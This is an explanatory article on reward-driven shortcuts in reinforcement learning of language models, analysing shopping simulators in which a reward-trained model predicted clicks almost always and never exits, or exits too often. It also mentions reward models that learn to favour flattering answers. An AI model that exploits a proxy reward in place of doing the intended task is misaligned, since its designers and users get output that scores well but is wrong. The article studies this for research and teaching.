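# Reward-driven shortcuts in reinforcement learning of language models: favoured actions, ignored actions and lost diversity

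## What is a reward-driven shortcut in a language model?

A reward-driven shortcut is a behaviour that a language model learns in training because it earns a good score, although the designers wanted something else. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict whether real people in an online shop would next click on something, type into a box or end the session. When trained with reward alone, the model almost always predicted a click and never predicted the end of a session, although 40 of the 902 recorded steps in the test were exits.

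Shops and researchers want such simulators partly for usability testing, but a simulated customer that cannot give up is of little use for estimating how many real customers give up. Explaining how training produces such a customer requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

### Policies, imitation and reward

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many trials, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because this brings more reward.

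A language model is also a policy. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. The meaning of *action* depends on the task. In mathematics, an action is usually the whole answer, while for a model that operates a website, it is one click, typed query or tool call. A *rollout* is a single output sampled for a prompt.

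The probability of each action matters as much as which action is most likely. A policy that gives "end the session" a probability of 4% on every page will leave about four times in a hundred pages. If training lowers that probability to 0.01%, the policy will almost never leave, even though the action is still available.

Designers can shape these probabilities in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) they collect examples, such as the logged actions of real shoppers, and adjust the model so that it gives those examples a higher probability. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the update makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, writes both methods as one formula for the direction in which the parameters $\theta$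 move:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \text{data}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} c(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is an output with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make token $o_t$ more probable, and the coefficient $c$ scales that change and sets its sign. In SFT the outputs come from the recorded examples and $c$ is always 1, so a recorded exit has the same weight as a recorded click. In reinforcement learning the policy generates the outputs and $c$ depends on the reward. Because $c$ can be negative, the model can also learn from examples of what to avoid, which imitation does not provide.

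### One step of GRPO

Wang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another instead.

1. Take a prompt and sample a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.)
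2. Score each rollout, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the *advantage* of rollout $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

5. Update the parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

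Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one shopping step. Two match what the real customer did and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight score the same, whether all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in that case. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, does this.

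Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts agree. Some researchers therefore leave the division out, but this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two rollouts succeed.

GRPO also limits how far a step can go. It averages the following quantity over the tokens $t$ of each rollout $i$, then over the rollouts in the group, and adjusts the parameters to raise the result:

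$$\min\big(w_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \bar{w}_{i,t}\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, and $\bar{w}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Once $w_{i,t}$ is beyond that range in the desired direction, the clipped term contributes no further gradient for that token. The last term penalises departure from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning. It measures departure by the *KL divergence*, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another and depends on the order in which they are compared. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04; *AgentMath*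 left the penalty out to encourage exploration.

The advantage ranks a handful of the policy's own attempts at one prompt against each other. It does not measure whether the policy overall clicks or leaves about as often as people do.

### Proxy rewards and shortcuts

A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that designers use in training in place of what they want. The designers of a shopping simulator want it to behave like real shoppers, but a computer can check only whether the predicted action matches the one in the log. Wang and colleagues used an *exact-match reward*, which is 1 if the action type and every required field match the record and 0 otherwise. For a click, the model must name the right page element, and for a typed query, it must name the right box and give the right words. They multiplied this reward by a difficulty weight and added a smaller component for well-formed output.

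For chatbots, the proxy is usually a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between answers. Lambert calls the damage caused by optimising such a score too hard over-optimisation. He distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model's score improves on new examples too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the task.

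The term *shortcut learning*, as used here, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to several findings previously known by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when the data change in a way that the intended rule would still handle. In one of its examples, a network recognises cows in photographs when they stand on grass but fails when a cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grassland, so detecting grass scored nearly as well as detecting cows. Testing the network on photographs from the same source would not show which rule it had learned.

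They extend the idea to reinforcement learning with the example of a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply it to reward models, which can come to favour long, agreeable or flattering answers because the answers that people preferred in the training data tended to have those features. The shortcut then starts in the reward model, and the policy learns it from the reward model's scores. The shopping simulator used a rule that compared fields instead of a learned reward model, so the shortcut there arose in the policy.

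The simulator also differs from the cow example in that its failure showed up in ordinary test data, where a count by action type was enough to reveal the missing exits. A definition that requires failure on changed data would miss this case, so from here on *shortcut* has a slightly wider meaning, a rule that scores well in training by using a feature that is not what makes the action right. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this meaning when they list, among shortcut strategies, concentrating on the majority group in a dataset and accepting high error rates for everyone else.

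The feature behind a shortcut is often a *surface cue*, a conspicuous part of the input that can prompt an action without showing that the action is right. Examples are a large button labelled "Buy now" and a tag in a prompt that mentions a search engine. A *high-cue action* is one that a strong surface cue points to. A *rare action* is one that is correct, or that humans take, in only a few situations. In the shopping data, exits are rare, at 208 of 5,856 recorded actions (3.6%), but they are how a shopper who does not want to buy anything finishes.

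### Frequency, conspicuousness and variety

Descriptions of such failures often conflate problems that have different causes and need different tests. A policy may choose the common action too often, as when people click in 86% of steps and the policy clicks in nearly all of them. It may choose the conspicuous action too often, whether or not that action is common. Or its outputs may lose variety, so that many samples for the same prompt are nearly alike. The extreme form of this last problem is usually called *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few outputs although others are equally valid or also occur.

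Common actions in a web shop are often also conspicuous, so it is hard to tell which of the two qualities leads a policy to favour them. Search and review buttons are prominent and account for more than a third of recorded clicks. Purchase buttons account for only 6.4%, yet Wang and colleagues report that the reward-only policy over-selected all three types of button, which they attribute to "strong surface cues". They did not vary the cues, so other causes remain possible, including the weights in their reward.

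*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) separates the conspicuous choice from the usual one more cleanly, using models that can call a web search or run Python code. After training with cues that suggested search, the models' rate of needless search calls rose by up to 39.2% on mathematics problems, where the tool they needed was code. Search was conspicuous on those problems but was not the usual choice.

A policy can lose variety even when it uses each type of action at the right frequency. For example, a simulated shopper might click, type and leave exactly as often as people do, but type "wireless earbuds" every time. Counting action types would not reveal this repetition. Conversely, a policy that only clicks may click dozens of different elements. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the majority answer among samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance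 that at least one sample was correct. This is consistent with a policy that has concentrated on answers it could already produce, though it does not directly measure variety.

### Why accuracy can hide a missing action

Suppose nine of ten recorded steps are clicks and one is an exit. A policy that always clicks has an *accuracy* (the share of all steps it gets right) of 90%, even though it never exits.

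*Recall* asks, for one action type, what share of the recorded cases the policy found. For clicks it is nine out of nine; for exits it is zero out of one. *Precision* asks the opposite question, what share of the policy's predictions of a type were right, and for clicks that is nine out of ten. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

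This gives an F1 of about 0.95 for clicks and zero for exits, which the policy never predicts. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, 0.47, so the single exit counts as much as the nine clicks together.

| Policy | Exits predicted | Accuracy | Recall for exits | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Exits three times, once correctly | 3 | 80% | 100% | 0.69 |
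| Exits once, at the wrong step | 1 | 80% | 0% | 0.44 |

The policy that exits three times loses ten points of accuracy but gains much more macro-F1, because it correctly identifies the exit. Wang and colleagues report macro-F1 for action types because their data are so imbalanced. With their three types, a policy that only clicks cannot score above one third, however accurate it is. Macro-F1 is less reliable in small samples, and in the ten-step example a single step determines half the score.

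The last row of the table shows why researchers also need an *action-distribution analysis*, which compares how often the policy chooses each type of action with how often it should. The policy that exits once, at the wrong step, matches the record perfectly in this analysis, with nine clicks and one exit, but has the worst macro-F1 of the three. Its error may not matter for estimating how many customers leave a shop, but it would give the wrong answer to anyone who wants to know which page made them leave.

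## What happened when a shopping simulator was trained on reward alone?

Wang and colleagues tested their reward-only simulator on 902 recorded shopping steps. People clicked in 786 of them, typed in 76 and left the shop in 40. The simulator clicked in 831, typed in 4 and never left. It still predicted the exact action more than three times as often as the same model did before training. Both results depend partly on how the researchers prepared the data and set the reward.

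### From browsing records to three actions

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, describes how the data was collected. The researchers recruited 84 Amazon customers, who installed a browser extension and shopped as usual for four weeks. The extension logged clicks, scrolling and typing along with the page on screen, and occasionally asked people why they had done something. Participants also answered a survey about their circumstances, shopping habits and personality, which the researchers used to create a *persona* (a profile) for each of them.

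Two thirds of the 28,904 actions in the full log are scrolls, and only 18.1% are clicks. The researchers removed scrolling, switching between tabs and moving between pages, which is partly why clicks dominate the remaining data. The 5,856 actions left, from 527 sessions by 49 people, consist of 5,051 clicks (86.3%), 597 text entries (10.2%) and 208 exits (3.6%).

The extension did not record exits, so the researchers added them. They split the log wherever a person had done nothing for 78 minutes, and again at each click on a purchase button, a category that includes "Add to Cart", "Buy Now" and the checkout button. They discarded sessions of fewer than five actions. Every remaining session ends with a purchase click or an exit.

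Exits are a small share of steps, but they end 208 of the 527 sessions (39%). The other 319 sessions end with a purchase click. The data contain only 321 purchase clicks, so almost every one ends a session. A simulator that cannot exit therefore cannot reproduce one of the two ways sessions end.

### What the model read and what it earned

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with about seven billion parameters that can read very long inputs. At each step, the prompt contained the persona, the person's earlier actions in the session and the code of the pages visited. If the prompt exceeded 65,000 tokens, the researchers removed the oldest pages first and kept the list of actions. The model had to write a short reason and then one action. The prompt defined exiting as what a shopper does when they are unsatisfied with the search results and do not want to buy anything.

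Wang and colleagues gave larger rewards for correct actions of types they considered difficult, because they wanted to discourage the model from settling on frequent, simple ones.

| Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct typed text | 2,000 |
| Correct click, most types | 1,000 |
| Correct click on a product option, such as size or colour | 10 |
| Correct click on a review or the search button | 1 |
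| Correct exit | 1 |
| Wrong click | 0 with reward alone, −1 after SFT |

The rarest type of action thus had the lowest weight. The researchers counted exits as easy, perhaps because the model doesn't have to name a button or reproduce any words. GRPO may have cancelled much of the difference between the weights, because it rescales rewards within each group of rollouts.

The experiment compared four versions of the model: untrained, trained with reward alone, trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and trained with SFT and then reward. Each SFT example needed a reason as well as an action, but shoppers had explained only 207 of their actions. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the missing reasons after seeing the page and the shopper's action.

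The two reward-trained versions differ in their reward as well as their starting point. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong clicks from the reward-only run because the penalty made training unstable. Although the penalty is only 1, compared with a reward of 1,000, it can matter because GRPO compares rollouts only within their group. Suppose that seven of eight well-formed rollouts are wrong clicks and the eighth is a wrong exit. With the penalty, the exit has an advantage of +2.65 and each click one of −0.38, although all eight are wrong. Without the penalty, every advantage is zero. The run that began from SFT therefore had some pressure against clicking that the reward-only run lacked.

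The amount of training also differed. SFT ran for 2,000 updates of 64 examples each, while reward training made two passes over the data in batches of 64. At most 4,954 shopping steps lie outside the test set, so if each example was one step, two passes took at most about 155 updates. Nobody knows whether the model would have started producing exits with longer reward-only training.

### More exact matches without more balance

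The main results are all percentages. Fine-grained accuracy gives credit for the right kind of click, such as a click on a review, even if the model names the wrong button. Session outcome measures whether the model correctly predicts if a session ends in a purchase or an exit.

| Measure | No training | Reward alone | SFT | SFT, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7.32 | 24.72 | 35.14 | 39.58 |
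| Macro-F1, action types | 33.43 | 31.17 | 72.66 | 78.50 |
| Fine-grained accuracy | 25.72 | 39.58 | 56.43 | 61.20 |
| Session outcome, weighted F1 | 41.11 | 40.51 | 66.29 | 79.45 |

Reward training alone raised the number of exact matches from 66 to 223 out of 902, but macro-F1 fell by about two points and the session-outcome score hardly changed. SFT more than doubled the untrained model's macro-F1, and reward training after SFT improved all four measures. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point, because after SFT the model already gives rare actions some probability.

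Their counts for the reward-only model show where the low macro-F1 comes from:

| Action | Recorded | Predicted | Correct type | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 786 | 831 | 739 | 94.0% |
| Type text | 76 | 4 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Exit | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Other | 0 | 67 | 0 | – |

The 67 "other" outputs were not among the three permitted types of action. The prompt may have contributed to them, since it refers to four types but defines only three. The model clicked at 92 of the 116 steps where a person typed or left.

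A policy that always clicks makes a useful baseline. Wang and colleagues do not report one, but their counts are enough to calculate it. The reward-only model chose the right type in 740 of 902 steps, or 82.0%. Always clicking would be right in 786, or 87.1%. For macro-F1, always clicking has a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 100% on clicks, which gives

$$F_{\text{click}} = \frac{2 \times 786}{902 + 786} \approx 0.931, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{0.931 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.310$$

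or 31.0%, against the reported 31.17% for the trained model. As a judge of whether a shopper will click, type or leave, the reward-only model was therefore about as good as a rule that ignores the page altogether.

The model was much better at choosing what to click. Reviews are the most common click target, and predicting a click on a review at every step would give a fine-grained accuracy of about 18% if the test steps resemble the whole dataset. The model reached 39.58%, so it must have used information from the page or the history. Its shortcut was in the type of action it predicted, but it still learned a good deal about which buttons get clicked.

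Wang and colleagues call the result *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how designers measure success. The label fits only partly. The reward-only model matched the record less often than the model trained with SFT alone, and fell even further behind the one trained with SFT and then reward. The paper does not report total rewards, but correct typing had the highest weight and the reward-only model got just one typed action even partly right, so it probably left a lot of reward uncollected. A policy can click too much because it has fully exploited the reward or because it has stopped at a mediocre solution, and the two problems have different remedies.

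### What became of the customers who left

The session-outcome score makes it possible to estimate what the model predicted when real customers gave up. In *OPeRA*, Wang and colleagues describe a test set of 90 sessions with the same counts of clicks, typed text and exits. If 40 of these sessions ended with an exit, 50 ended with a purchase click. The usual definition of a weighted F1 is then

$$\frac{50\,F_{\text{purchase}} + 40\,F_{\text{exit}}}{90}$$

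The reward-only model never predicted an exit, so $F_{\text{exit}}$ is zero, and the reported score of 40.51% implies an $F_{\text{purchase}}$ of about 0.729. The only whole-number counts that give this score are 46 purchase predictions at the ends of sessions, 35 of them correct. By this reckoning, the model wrongly predicted a purchase for 11 of the 40 customers who exited. For the other 29, it predicted something else, such as another click on a review. Predicting a purchase at the end of every session would score almost the same, at 39.7%.

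In this test the model always received the real customer's history, so its own mistakes did not carry over to the next step. A shop testing a new page would have to let the simulator run on its own. A policy that never exits would then continue until it clicked a purchase button or reached a step limit. Every session that finished before the limit would end in a purchase, compared with 61% of the sessions in the data.

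### Exits may have been missing before training

It would be natural to conclude that the reward taught the model not to leave. The evidence for this is thin, because other language models showed the same gap without any training on this task. In *OPeRA*, Wang and colleagues prompted four models to predict the same 902 actions:

| Model | Clicks | Typed text | Exits | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
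| Real shoppers | 786 | 76 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 819 | 54 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 865 | 21 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 843 | 48 | 0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 862 | 3 | 0 | 37 |

Llama's results closely resemble those of the reward-only Qwen model. Even GPT-4.1, which predicted 29 exits, missed 35 of the 40 real ones, so most of its exits were at the wrong steps. The researchers suggest that developers optimise language models to complete tasks, which in a shop means buying something. All four models had earlier training, possibly including reinforcement learning, so earlier rewards could still have contributed. But the comparison shows that a model can predict few or no exits before anyone rewards it for matching shoppers.

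Wang and colleagues give scores for the untrained Qwen model but no counts by action type. Its macro-F1 is 33.43%, and a model that gets only clicks right can score at most one third, so it must have recognised some typing or exits. Its session-outcome score is consistent with 50 purchase predictions, 37 of them correct, and no correct exits, although other combinations would give the same score. If that combination is right, the untrained model recognised some typing but no exits, and training on reward suppressed the typing and failed to introduce exits.

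The counts also record only one prediction per step, not the probability that the model assigned to leaving. If the researchers took the most likely output each time, a model could give leaving a probability of 4% on every page and still never predict it in 902 predictions. Sampling several outputs per step, or measuring the probabilities directly, would distinguish a model that rarely leaves from one that has practically lost the action.

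### Surface cue, frequency or payment?

The model clicked purchase, review and search buttons too often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to surface cues, but the data and the reward suggest other explanations.

| Target of click | Share of recorded clicks | Weight if correct | Reported as over-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 20.8% | 1 | Yes |
| Search | 15.1% | 1 | Yes |
| Product option | 13.9% | 10 | No |
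| Product link | 10.6% | 1,000 | No |
| Purchase | 6.4% | 1,000 | Yes |

Reviews and search are the two most frequent targets, so a policy that favoured common clicks would also over-select them. Of the three, only purchase can help show whether the model was following a cue or just favouring common clicks. The model favoured purchase even though it is less common than product options and product links, which is evidence against frequency being the whole explanation.

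The reward weights could explain why the model over-selected purchase buttons. The researchers do not list these buttons among the exceptions, so a correct purchase click presumably earned 1,000, compared with 1 for a review. Frequency would then explain the other two buttons, and none of the three would have been chosen for being conspicuous. But this would not explain why product links are missing from the list of over-selected clicks, since they are more common than purchase buttons and presumably earned the same.

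That may be because some names are easier to guess than others. The reward required the exact name of the page element. A search results page has many product links, each with a different name, while a product page has few purchase buttons, and their names recur across pages. In *SimTrace*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that 77.4% of the distinct target names in the same dataset occur only once. A model that guesses "add to cart" will therefore be exactly right more often than one that guesses a particular product. Wang and colleagues do not consider this possibility, and the counts they published are not enough to test it.

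Two of their additional runs help test whether the model was responding to a surface cue. In one, they cut the maximum input from 65,000 to 40,000 tokens, which removed more of the earlier pages but kept the current one. They observed that the model then overfitted to the purchase button. The session-outcome calculation used above gives 60 purchase predictions at the ends of sessions instead of 46, an increase one would expect if the model were responding to the current page. This is the best support for the surface-cue explanation, though it does not separate the effect of the button's label or prominence from that of its name or reward.

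The other run used a smaller Qwen model with three billion parameters. Its session-outcome score was 3.97%, so it recognised at most three of the 50 purchases. If the purchase button were conspicuous enough to attract any reward-trained model, this one should have clicked it more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to capture the user's intent, but they don't break down its clicks.

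A direct test would change only the cue. Researchers could rename a purchase button, move it down the page or make a review link equally prominent, while keeping the correct action and its reward fixed. Without such an experiment, "strong surface cues" is a plausible description of the three buttons rather than a demonstrated cause.

The model over-selected review, search and purchase clicks, but it probably also predicted other targets correctly at times. These three types of click make up 36.5% of all recorded actions. If the test steps have a similar mix, a model that predicted only these three could not reach the reported fine-grained accuracy of 39.58%.

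### Context, model size and personas

Changing the model's input or size affected how well it chose buttons but did not restore the missing types of action. Exact match and macro-F1 are again given as percentages.

| Reward-only run | Exact match | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, 65,000 tokens | 24.72 | 31.17 |
| Without persona | 26.27 | 31.20 |
| Without reasons | 12.64 | 31.20 |
| 40,000 tokens | 18.85 | 31.14 |
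| 3B model, 65,000 tokens | 18.07 | 31.30 |

Exact match varies by a factor of two across these five runs, but macro-F1 stays within 0.3 points of the 31.0% that always clicking would score. The near-absence of typing and exits is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five runs share a dataset and a model family.

Personas had little effect on the reward-only model but a large effect on the model trained with SFT and then reward. Without personas, the second model's exact match fell only from 39.58% to 37.80%, but its macro-F1 fell from 78.50% to 66.67% and its session-outcome score from 79.45% to 59.73%. With another person's persona, its macro-F1 was even lower, at 38.88%, not far above the score for always clicking.

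Wang and colleagues infer that personas help the model predict when a particular shopper will stop. But the test set in *OPeRA* covers only 15 people, and if the training data included other sessions by the same people, the model could have used the personas to recognise them. It might then have learned that a given person usually leaves, without learning what about the person or the page makes leaving likely. Testing the model on people with no sessions in the training data would distinguish between these explanations.

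### Reliability and later work

The central finding is that none of the model's 902 predictions was an exit, when about 40 would have been if it had left as often as people do. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test steps. Smaller differences are less certain. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs with different random seeds, and they tested one model family on one dataset from one shop.

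The paper's figures for SFT alone also disagree. The main results give a macro-F1 of 72.66% and a session-outcome score of 66.29%, while the table on personas gives 75.28% and 75.85% for what appears to be the same model, and exact match is identical in both. Adding reward training after SFT improved the session outcome by 13.2 points if the main results are right, or by 3.6 if the persona table is. According to the text, the reward-only model never predicts typing, but the counts show four such predictions. This discrepancy hardly matters, since only one of the four was on a step where the person typed.

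Wang and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Later researchers have changed the reward and the training data, but *SimTrace*, the closest follow-up on the same test set, did not repeat the reward-only run. Lu and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and always applied SFT before reinforcement learning. They objected to exact match because it treats all wrong buttons the same. A model that predicts a click on one recommended product when the shopper clicked on the next is partly right about the shopper's behaviour, but gets no reward.

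The reward gives partial credit based on how much of the predicted name overlaps with the real one. It also gives credit for naming a button that exists on the page, choosing the right type of action and producing well-formed output. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved exact match, action-type F1 and action-type accuracy by 1.7% to 5.0% over SFT. In one case, it changed a wrong prediction, a click on a review image, to the shopper's actual click on "add to cart". Because every run began with SFT, the experiment cannot show whether partial credit would have prevented the collapse into clicking.

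A broader criticism is that all these rewards are based on one step at a time. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) notes that recent simulators trained by reinforcement learning still base their rewards mainly on whether each action matches the log, and argues for optimising whole sessions instead. In this test, a model that never exits gets at most 4.4% of steps wrong as a result, but it gets the ending wrong in 44% of sessions.

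## Why does one reward produce too many clicks and another too many exits?

Three months before *Customer-R1*, several of the same researchers published *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a shopping simulator. They designed it to address the opposite concern, that a reward-trained model would end every session at once because leaving is the only action with no details to get wrong. The final version (2026) appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Whether clicking or leaving earns more reward depends on the data as well as on how the reward is defined, and the two papers differ in both.

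### The task and its frequent exits

The task is nearly the same as in *Customer-R1*, except that there are no personas and the model types and submits a query in a single action. Zhang and colleagues turned 52,137 sessions from a large online shop into 176,949 training examples and 1,879 test examples. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (three billion parameters), with SFT and then 500 steps of GRPO.

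Exits make up 25% of the training examples, compared with 3.6% of the actions in *OPeRA*. Part of the difference was already in the logs, which come from the ShopCART dataset. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the dataset with 31,865 sessions, in which exits make up 11.9% of actions (27,433 of 230,965) and end 86% of sessions.

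The rest seems to come from how the researchers chose examples. The *Shop-R1* examples include 44,883 exits, again 86% of the number of sessions, so the researchers apparently kept nearly every exit and dropped many clicks and queries. They made clicks and queries each somewhat more common than exits to keep the model from overfitting to the easy action, but exits were still about twice as common as in the logs.

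### When leaving pays better than clicking

Neither paper compares the reward for always clicking with the reward for always leaving, but their counts are enough to do so. Under a plain exact-match reward, a policy that always exits earns 1 whenever the shopper left, so its average reward is $p_T$, the share of exits in the data. A policy that always clicks earns 1 only when the shopper clicked and the policy names the right element. If $p_C$ is the share of clicks and $q$ is the chance of naming the right element at those steps, its average reward is $p_C\,q$. Always exiting therefore pays better when

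$$q < \frac{p_T}{p_C}$$

Wang and colleagues counted 208 exits and 5,051 clicks in *OPeRA*, so a model earns more reward by always clicking than by always exiting if it names the right element in more than about 4.1% of clicks (208/5,051). Their reward-only model, which collapsed to clicks, named the right element in at least 222 of 786 recorded clicks, or 28%.

The formula can also include partial credit. Suppose a click at the right step earns $c$ even if it names the wrong element, and naming the right one adds $w$, both as multiples of the reward for a correct exit. Always exiting then pays better when

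$$q < \frac{p_T/p_C - c}{w}$$

| Data | Exits per 100 clicks | Reward for a click at the right step | Exiting pays better if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OPeRA* | 4.1 | 1 for the right element | 4.1% |
| *OPeRA* | 4.1 | 10 for the right element | 0.4% |
| ShopCART | at least 13.5 | 1 for the right element | at least 13.5% |
| *Shop-R1* training data | 68.7 | 1 for the right element | 68.7% |
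| *Shop-R1* training data | 68.7 | 0.5 for clicking, 0.5 more for the right element | 37.4% |

The figure for ShopCART is a lower bound because Lu and colleagues do not count clicks separately from queries.

The same exact-match reward can therefore favour either clicking or exiting. On the *OPeRA* data, even a model that is poor at guessing the right element would earn more by clicking. On the *Shop-R1* data, a model that names the right element in half of all clicks would still earn more by always exiting. Models of this kind are probably much less accurate than that, since the best exact match that Lu and colleagues obtained on ShopCART, across all types of action, was 17.26%.

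### What the Shop-R1 reward pays for

Zhang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a schedule that gives partial credit. Any output in the required format earns 0.5, and the rest depends on the action:

| Action | Right type | Details present | Details correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.3 | – | – |
| Click | 0.3 | 0.2 for naming an element | 1,000 × similarity of the name |
| Query | 0.3 | 0.1 for naming a box, 0.1 for giving text | 0.1 × similarity of the box's name, 1,000 × similarity of the text |

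Similarity is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of one text appears in the same order in another. Similarity counts only above a threshold, for example 0.75 in the paper. A fully correct click thus earns 1,001 and a correct exit earns 0.8. The researchers chose the factor of 1,000 because a page can have thousands of elements to choose from. They also added a small reward for reasons the model wrote with confidence, whether or not they were right.

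The next table gives the average reward per step for three constant policies on the training data. It leaves out the confidence reward. It also assumes that the model gets credit for details only when the type is right, and that it never outputs the right box for a query.

| Policy | No names or queries correct | 1% of names or queries correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Always click | 0.68 | 4.33 |
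| Always submit a query | 0.69 | 4.54 |

Always exiting earns the least reward, even for a model that gets no details right. With this partial credit, exits would have to outnumber clicks by more than five to three before always exiting could earn more than always clicking. If the model gets element names and query texts right equally often, always submitting queries earns the most, because queries are slightly more common in the data. Always clicking earns more once the model gets names right about 5% more often than queries, in relative terms. After SFT, the model named the right element in 34 of the 59 recorded clicks where it chose to click, but gave the right text in only 26 of the 104 recorded queries where it chose to type. These were probably the easier cases, but they suggest that always clicking was the constant policy with the highest reward by the time reward training began.

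Penalising all failures equally would not have discouraged exits, because GRPO gives the same advantages whether every failure earns 0 or −1, as Zhang and colleagues prove in an appendix. A penalty changes what the model learns only if it targets one kind of mistake, as the −1 for wrong clicks did in *Customer-R1*.

### Most of the improvement came from exits

*Shop-R1* reports exact-match accuracy of 27.72% for its trained model, compared with 16.76% for SFT alone, a relative gain of 65%. But exits make up 512 of the 1,879 test examples, so a policy that always exits would score 27.25%. The trained model got 521 examples right, nine more than that policy would.

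The last three columns show how the model reached this score. For each type of action, they give the percentage of recorded actions for which the model chose the right type.

| Model | Exact match | Clicks | Queries | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 0.32 | 38.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 3B, SFT | 16.76 | 8.6 | 15.4 | 49.8 |
| 3B, SFT, then exact-match reward | 16.55 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 45.5 |
| 3B, SFT, then *Shop-R1* reward | 27.72 | 10.3 | 28.7 | 81.8 |
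| 0.5B, SFT, then *Shop-R1* reward | 27.72 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 97.1 |
| Always exit (calculated) | 27.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Of the 206 exact matches that the 3B model gained over SFT, 164 were exits, 25 were queries and 17 were clicks. It still got 51 clicks and 51 queries exactly right, which a constant policy cannot do. But it clicked at only about one in ten of the steps where a person clicked. The *Customer-R1* model did almost the reverse, finding 94% of clicks and no exits.

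The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, took the shortcut almost completely even with the full reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it matched the larger model's score by predicting too many exits. (Its results by type imply an exact match of 28.2%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

When the researchers gave the 3B model only the latest step instead of the whole session, exact match fell from 27.72% to 14.74%, and most of the lost correct answers were exits. The number of correct answers fell from 521 to 277, a loss of 244. Only 102 of the original 521 were clicks or queries, so at least 142 of the lost answers were exits. The main cause therefore cannot be the one the researchers give, which is that the model had difficulty producing exact button labels and queries without the detail of the earlier pages.

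### Both shortcuts appeared when the researchers removed parts of the method

The researchers also trained versions of the 3B model with one part of the method removed or replaced:

| Change | Exact match | Action-type accuracy | Action-type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.72 | 36.40 | 31.28 |
| No reward for confident reasons | 26.93 | 37.25 | 33.74 |
| No factor of 1,000 | 27.83 | 27.20 | 11.70 |
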